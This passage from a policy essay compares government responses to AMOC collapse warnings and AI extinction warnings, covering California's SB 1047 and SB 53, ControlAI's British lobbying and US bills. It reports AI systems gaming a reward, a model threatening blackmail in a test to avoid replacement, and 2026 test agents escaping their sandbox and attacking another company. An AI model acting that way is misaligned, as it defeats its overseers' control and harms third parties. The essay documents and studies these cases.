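In October 2024, 44 scientists, including Rahmstorf, Lenton and Drijfhout, signed the *Open Letter by Climate Scientists to the Nordic Council of Ministers*, the body through which the Nordic governments cooperate. The letter warned that a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would have "devastating and irreversible impacts" and said that adapting to it was not a viable option. It also called the probability of a collapse "highly uncertain". The IPCC had only medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse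 abruptly before 2100, which did not reassure the signatories. They asked ministers to assess the risk and take steps to minimise it, for example by pressing other countries to cut emissions faster.

The council sponsored a workshop in Finland a year later, and the researchers' report appeared in February 2026. The Icelandic Met Office's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation* (2026) confirms that the letter was part of the motivation for both. The report recommended deep emission cuts, long-term funding for ocean monitoring and an early-warning system. Unlike the letter, it also called for adaptation, with plans that would work whether or not the AMOC collapses. The ministers had thus acknowledged the risk and paid for a workshop, a very small commitment, while the monitoring and the warning system were still only recommendations.

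In November 2025 Iceland's climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, said that the possible collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) had gone before the National Security Council as a "potential existential threat", the first climate phenomenon to do so, according to Radio Canada International's *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse* (2025). He said that ministries would be on alert and would coordinate a response while the government assessed what further research and policies it needed. He told 420ppm, in *Collapse of the AMOC*, that the step brought in all the relevant ministries, not only those responsible for the environment.

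These accounts rely on the minister's own statements, and the steps he described amount to high-level acknowledgement. The scientists' letter does not contain the word "existential", so the minister went further than the experts, as Mathews did in 1976 when he presented a possible pandemic as a million expected deaths. Iceland's move partly fits securitisation theory, since an official named an existential threat and took it to a security body. But it does not count as successful securitisation in the Copenhagen School's sense, because coordination and study are ordinary government work.

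Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded 27 projects on forecasting tipping points, according to Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, who also list several international research projects on the subject. Such projects could give governments earlier warning, but they do not reduce the risk of collapse. To reduce that risk, the scientists want faster cuts in emissions, which cost far more than a workshop or a research grant and threaten large industries. The Nordic governments have responded most readily to the cheapest of the letter's requests.

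### Did the wording cause the hostility?

Other politicians have dismissed climate warnings altogether, as President Trump did at Davos. The language of tipping points cannot have started this, because the charge of alarmism is older. In 2003, more than two years before Hansen's lecture, the Republican senator James Inhofe suggested in a Senate speech that man-made global warming was a hoax.

Alarming language may still have made the hostility worse. A phrase such as "no redemption" makes it easy to portray a scientist as a preacher, and a headline about inevitable collapse is easy to mock when the next study is more cautious. But showing that such language changed a government's policy would require examples of officials who accepted the plain version of the science and turned against it after hearing the dramatic one. Inhofe is not an example, because he had rejected the science itself.

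The Nordic response is also evidence against a simple link between dramatic wording and dismissal. Ministers there received a letter warning of catastrophe and paid for an assessment. They had special reasons to listen, since a collapse would hit their own countries hardest and the assessment cost little. A government that depends on oil revenue or on voters who distrust climate policy would have been much less receptive to the warning, however mildly the scientists had phrased it.

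Kopp's warning about 1.5°C concerns a different audience, the negotiators who mistook a political target for a physical threshold. They trust the scientists but could stop trusting them after a false alarm, whereas people who already call climate change a hoax have little trust to lose.

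## The AI extinction warnings of 2023 and how governments answered

The AI researchers who warned of human extinction in 2023 were describing systems nobody had built yet, so they had to rely on reasoning and on the behaviour of much weaker models. Climate scientists who warn about tipping points can at least measure the ice sheets and currents that worry them.

### Why some researchers fear losing control

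In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a system tries many actions and is rewarded for those that score well. It learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what its developers wanted. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives a well-known example. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race.

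Researchers worry about the same mismatch in a system that can make plans and act on the internet. Such a system cannot achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it might resist shutdown even if nobody trained it to. The committee's staff describe tests in which models did something similar. Researchers told one of Anthropic's Claude 4 models that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. The tests were artificial, and the staff note that experts disagree considerably about the size of the risk.

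People could also lose control of AI gradually. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which governments and companies build AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, until the systems far exceed human understanding.

Officials must therefore choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late, much as officials did over the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

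### From the pause letter to Bletchley

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote its question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started his own AI company the same year.

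On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

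The sentence is a pure example of extreme framing, since it names the worst outcome and gives no probability, date or remedy. But it contains no prophecy or judgement, and it compares AI with dangers that governments already plan for. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further by describing the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had agreed only that both deserved priority. The release also called it crucial to deal with the harm that AI was already causing.

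Unlike in the swine flu and Atlantic circulation cases, where politicians used stronger language than the experts, the strongest warnings about AI came from experts and executives, and politicians repeated or softened them. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The following month Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI completely, but added that people need not lose sleep over it and that he did not want to be alarmist.

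Sunak then hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction. Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and study their risks.

Many governments had thus acknowledged the warnings, and at least one had made a commitment. The extinction statement cannot explain the whole commitment, because the institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had announced with £100 million in April 2023, a month after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. ChatGPT's sudden popularity had also given ministers a reason to take an interest in AI. And although the prime minister was talking about a threat to humanity, his government responded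 with a research body that relied on companies to let it test their models, which falls well short of the extraordinary measures described in securitisation theory.

### A committee that accepted catastrophe but not extinction

Three months after the Bletchley summit, the Lords committee complained that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It wanted ministers to pay more attention to commercial opportunities and more immediate dangers, and it called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated".

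The committee still took severe risks seriously. It defined a catastrophe as roughly 1,000 or more deaths in Britain or more than £10 billion in damage, and said one was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that such an event, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to work out how a catastrophe might happen, and recommended mandatory tests for the riskiest models, saying that relying on companies' voluntary promises would be naive.

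It based its view of extinction on conflicting evidence. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had signed the extinction statement, called such models only "a piece of the puzzle". He said they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that solving this would take more than 20 years. By September 2025, the California committee's staff were describing AI agents that planned and completed multi-step tasks with little human oversight.

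The Lords committee thought it "highly likely" that existential risks would not materialise within ten years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent, which would leave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the risks would materialise. That is hard to reconcile with "exaggerated". The committee may have meant a much smaller chance, because it also used the word "remote", which means 5 per cent or less on the same scale. Its calm wording made it hard to see that the two phrases imply very different levels of risk, much as "low likelihood" confused the officials in the Met Office's workshops.

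The committee's response fits the credibility account poorly, because its members heard the extinction claim, rejected its strongest version for the near future, and still asked for tougher rules than the government had planned. In a later debate on the report, one peer said he was deeply worried by the "breakneck pace" of development (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). Campaigners from ControlAI soon took the extinction warning directly to members of both houses.

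### Paris and the change of name

The American government's tone changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and said he suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted protection from competitors.

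Vance was questioning the speakers' motives, as the credibility account would predict. But the speech does not show that the word "extinction" had turned him against the warnings. The new administration wanted fewer rules for AI and a lead over China, so it would have had the same reasons to resist a warning in milder language. Bareis and colleagues suggest that Vance's ties to technology investors helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with what he said in Paris.

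Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change therefore signalled a retreat from work on some of AI's present harms more than from work on its most extreme ones. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The institute had by then survived both a change of government in 2024 and the renaming, while British pandemic planning had less follow-through after Exercise Cygnus.

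### Two California bills

Two California bills allow a closer test of wording, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both on the same subject. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
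| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Those using more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
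| Highest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

In both bills, legislators had turned a warning about human extinction into much smaller harms that a court could recognise. SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, whereas SB 53 sets the number at fifty. Fifty deaths is far below the Lords committee's 1,000 and the tenth of humanity that Sundaram and Mani require for a global catastrophe.

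SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first offence would have been over $10 million, at least ten times the limit in SB 53. An early draft was stricter still. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it included a "positive safety determination", a finding that a developer could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in a model.

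Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, objected to both the risks SB 1047 focused on and the duties it imposed. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She also argued that it relied on safety standards that did not exist yet, that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off, and that developers would stop sharing their models freely. KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The California Chamber of Commerce and OpenAI also opposed it.

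Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, wrote that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction. He said the bill focused on dangers such as engineered viruses and attacks on the electricity grid, not existential risk, and that its shutdown requirement covered only models still in the developer's possession. As in earlier cases, some of the apocalyptic language came from people who wanted the warning dismissed. But the bill did have a link to the extinction warnings, since Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft it.

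### Milder words or lighter duties?

Newsom did not give extreme language as a reason for his veto. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of their actual dangers, and that it was not based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

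That cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also selects models by the amount of computing they need, and adds a test of the company's revenue. The experts Newsom appointed after the veto had advised against tests based on company size. Newsom signed SB 53 even though business groups had pointed this out in their letter on the bill.

SB 53 addresses the loss of human control over AI more directly than SB 1047 did. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, names "loss of control" among the possible catastrophic risks. The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The version of SB 1047 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) refers to models acting "with limited human oversight" but does not list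 evading human control as a separate danger.

The publicity did become milder. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) uses the phrase "commonsense guardrails" and devotes a section to the state's dominance in AI. But a governor's office will naturally describe a law favorably once the governor has decided to sign it, so this language may have resulted from the decision.

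There is stronger evidence that lighter duties helped SB 53 succeed where SB 1047 had failed. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". To answer opponents, legislators had dropped the requirement for outside audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic said it supported the bill partly because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". SB 53 kept two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had liked, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing centre.

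The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. They objected to the revenue test, the whistleblower rules, the fines and the risk of exposing trade secrets, and none of these objections was about alarmism.

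Newsom also trusted the messenger. The experts he had appointed warned plainly in their report that capable AI systems might learn to deceive the people overseeing them. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the report with providing "a roadmap". This fits Meyer's finding that warnings work better when they come from people with access to the decision-maker. Distance from the extinction statement might also have helped, since the Center for AI Safety's political arm had campaigned for SB 1047 but did not sponsor SB 53. That distance was small, though, because the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, publicly supported SB 53.

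A comparison of two bills is not enough to separate all these influences. Congress had also failed to act in the meantime, which Newsom mentioned as a reason for a state law. Still, lighter duties are the more likely explanation, because the second bill sharply reduced the duties and fines while describing the danger, if anything, more explicitly.

New York also weakened its bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 caps them at $1 million. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a comparable law in July 2026 that restored a duty California had dropped, requiring large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the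 first state law to do so.

### Did extinction talk serve the industry?

Some critics argue that the warnings of 2023 were useful to the companies whose leaders signed them. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, but AI executives, he says, drew attention to an enormous future danger while politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and a costly European law, the AI Act. In his view, this made the present harms look small and let the companies present themselves as the only ones who could control the technology. He notes that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds after repeating the extinction warning.

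Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims without much support. Few of the papers considered the companies, infrastructure and political decisions that any powerful AI would depend on. But the researchers left out blogs, books and other work without peer review, which they say dominates the debate. Their review is therefore better evidence about the weakness of the journal literature than about the strongest arguments for the risk.

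Several points count against the charge that the warnings were an industry strategy. A non-profit group published the extinction statement, and many signatories were academics with no AI company to protect. The industry was also divided. No Meta leader signed, and Cohere's chief scientist played down the danger when he spoke to the Lords committee. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it unlikely that executives made a secret agreement. He suggests that they saw how powerful the story was and used it.

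European law did not immediately become easier on the companies either. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, but the act that became law in 2024 included them, with additional duties for the largest models. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the act a few months after her speech, but the Commission did not formally propose delaying and loosening parts of it until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

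OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against Vance's suspicion that large firms wanted strict rules to keep out smaller competitors, since a company with that aim would probably have welcomed a bill aimed at expensive models. But OpenAI had also warned of extinction before resisting a binding law, which fits Kayser-Bril's account that executives preferred voluntary promises. Wiener said the bill mainly required the largest developers to carry out safety tests they had already promised to perform.

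Anthropic's support for SB 53 is similarly ambiguous. It told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it already followed and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Such a law was in its commercial interest, but a company worried about the danger would also want it. The tobacco industry's internal papers eventually revealed what its executives had known about smoking, but Kayser-Bril cites no comparable documents from AI companies. The companies' lobbying alone cannot show whether their leaders believed the warnings they signed.

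## Briefing British lawmakers on extinction risk, 2024 to 2026

Seven months after the Lords committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated, the campaign group ControlAI began meeting British politicians to persuade them that the concerns were not exaggerated. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI so much more capable than people that people might lose control of it. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

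García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the campaign she led. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 first briefings, 126 of them directly to parliamentarians and 14 only to their staff. About 42 per cent were for MPs, 35 per cent for members of the House of Lords, and 22 per cent for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

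She asked the politicians to support a short statement. It first says that Nobel prizewinners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies want the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security. Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

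ControlAI showed the statement to several MPs and staff members, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. ControlAI kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the number had passed 125 by July. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and MPs ranging from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right.

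### How support grew

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. García Martínez first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow, so she also wrote to others and kept following up. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest, because early supporters felt they were taking a risk. The number of supporters then grew steadily with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, who found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so.

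In 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that provides more figures. It is not fully independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They also gave ControlAI a chance to comment on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

They report that about 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026, so briefings can explain only about 80 of the 125 signatures it had by then. The assessment attributes another five to ten signatures to emails from the public. Many of the rest probably came through colleagues, which fits García Martínez's account.

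The success rate had also risen, from one in three in May 2025. ControlAI's staff had improved their explanation, and a longer list of supporters made signing safer. García Martínez also points to outside causes, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

### What the briefers think worked

García Martínez introduced the risk of human extinction from AI by handing politicians the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the list of signatories. She explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that if she had opened a meeting by asserting that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would have asked how AI could do that, and a policy adviser from a campaign group lacked the authority to answer convincingly. Some politicians were surprised that the signatories included people building the technology, and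 she used this to start explaining why those people were worried.

Some politicians distrusted this appeal to the executives' authority because they thought the executives were exaggerating how powerful AI was in order to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same.

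García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she briefed had only a passing familiarity with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. García Martínez compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them.

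One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing by García Martínez to ask what he or she could do. The politician could go home "very aware" and still not know how to act. After that, García Martínez mentioned the available next steps earlier in her briefings.

She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to need different approaches, but their party mattered less than whether they had studied computing or worked on problems such as climate change. She gave every party the same message because she thought politicians would notice inconsistencies and stop trusting her. People in Parliament hear confident lobbyists all day, so she thinks confidence is "cheap and often suspect" and advises campaigners to say how sure they are of each claim and when a question is outside their expertise.

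This evidence comes from practical experience. García Martínez did not give some politicians the list of experts and withhold it from others, so she cannot know which of her habits won the signatures.

### Would a milder statement have done better?

More than 125 politicians signed, so the prediction that nobody would was wrong. This does not show that the word "extinction" helped, because ControlAI never offered a similar group of politicians a version without it. A statement about losing control of AI might have attracted more signatures, or politicians might have ignored it as one more complaint about technology.

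The statement's wording also protected its signatories. "Extinction" appears only in the sentence about what experts have said, and that sentence is true however small the danger is. The signatories' own claim is about national and global security. They call for regulation that Labour had promised before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signed was only asking the party to carry out its manifesto. The statement does not mention the prohibition that ControlAI wants.

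García Martínez relies on signatures because politicians are usually too polite to say that a briefing wasted their time. A signature is better evidence than a compliment, but signing requires little commitment. Politicians who agree to a 45-minute meeting about superintelligence are also likely to be more open to the subject than colleagues who ignored the invitation. By May 2026, 93 of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons.

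The assessment calls the campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, after comparing it with eight others. The comparison looks less favourable when it is limited to MPs and peers, as the assessment's figures for four of the campaigns show:

| Campaign | What politicians supported | Support at Westminster | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on superintelligence | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 5.8 |
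| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5½ years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 9.8 |

The assessment starts counting in December 2024. Counting from García Martínez's first briefings that September would lower ControlAI's average to under five a month.

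ControlAI was still unusually efficient. It had about three people working on the British Parliament, while Friends of the Earth had ten to twenty. Signing a parliamentary motion also commits an MP to very little. When the People's Pledge began, polls already showed 61 per cent support for a referendum, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. But Friends of the Earth got the law it campaigned for, the Climate Change Act, within those three and a half years.

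### From signatures to a bill

Politicians began to raise superintelligence in Parliament in the winter of 2025–26, encouraged by ControlAI and other campaigners. The MP who opened a debate on AI on 10 December 2025 thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help, according to Parallel Parliament.

Some of the speeches were openly apocalyptic. On 8 January 2026 a peer told the Lords that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. In the same speech, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the peer recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI prevents people from switching it off. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament.

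Ministers answered cautiously. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already written as a junior technology minister that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In January Baroness Lloyd told Lord Hunt that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could build it (Parallel Parliament). In February Lord Leong, also speaking for the government, acknowledged that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament).

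On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group of ControlAI's supporters proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI advised on the amendment, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it.

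On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict work that leads towards it, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The bill covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can displace or get round the human authorities. Like the California legislators, ControlAI replaced extinction with a legal test, but a court would find this one harder to apply than California's count of fifty deaths.

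Sobel also argued mainly from sovereignty. He called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urged MPs to "take back control", the slogan of the Brexit campaign. Other supporters still spoke of extinction. Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote in a commentary for the defence institute RUSI that humanity would not get a second chance to avoid "engineering our own extinction" (Browne, 2026).

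Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because it asked for an actual ban. But by then the signatories were responding to more than the extinction warning, since an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test in July and attacked another company.

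The government said the bill was not the right approach. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable.

In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to inspect or stop a dangerous model. The next day, the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

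### What the government has committed to

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and brought his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the cabinet. Narayan soon argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary power and data centres and copyright law prevented companies from training such a model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that copies material without a licence may be sued, but that is different from a ban on training.

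On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his commitments:

- a cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair
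- another £500 million for testing advanced models, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils
- an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027

The compact would rest on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The government also promised to pass its cyber security bill, with tougher rules for essential services and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government did not include Sobel's shutdown power in its description of the bill, and it announced no law on the most advanced models.

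*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham attributes his change of position to the AI Security Institute, the AI companies and other world leaders. He does not credit ControlAI, which had briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor. The institute had written to him the day before that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said this was highly uncertain. The passages he read aloud did not mention extinction, and he told MPs he did not want to alarm anybody.

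A cautious letter from the government's own experts therefore seems to have influenced Burnham more directly than the signatures did. It arrived at a favourable moment, because suspected AI-assisted hackers had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The campaign may still have helped by making more MPs willing to question him. But ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, while companies had much better access to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies and about one with ControlAI, according to the assessment. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so this unequal access isn't evidence of improper influence.

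*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models. Companies can withhold models without such a law. In September the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Two years after ControlAI's first briefings, the government had put money and diplomatic effort into addressing the risk but had still not introduced the binding regulation that the statement asked for.

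## The AI warnings in Washington in autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office. Officials who heard extinction warnings that autumn could therefore cite a recent case of AI systems escaping their developer's control and attacking another company, which officials in 2023 could not.

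The agents' aim seems to have been mundane. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Sanders's office quoted the agents' eeriest messages, including "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational."

### A bill, a resignation and a number

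On 3 September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

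Despite its name, the ban covers more than AI that far surpasses people. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise it as covering any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Like Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, this was a securitising move, because the sponsors named a threat to everyone and asked for exceptional powers to stop it.

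Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the following week, after four months as a researcher there, and gave up his shares. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

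Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment), publicly agreed with him. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10 per cent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Coxon described what other people believed could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for a period ending around 2036. Press reports soon combined the two statements into one warning from insiders that AI could end humanity within ten years.

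### How Congress divided

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender's (2026) *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that on 14 September a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

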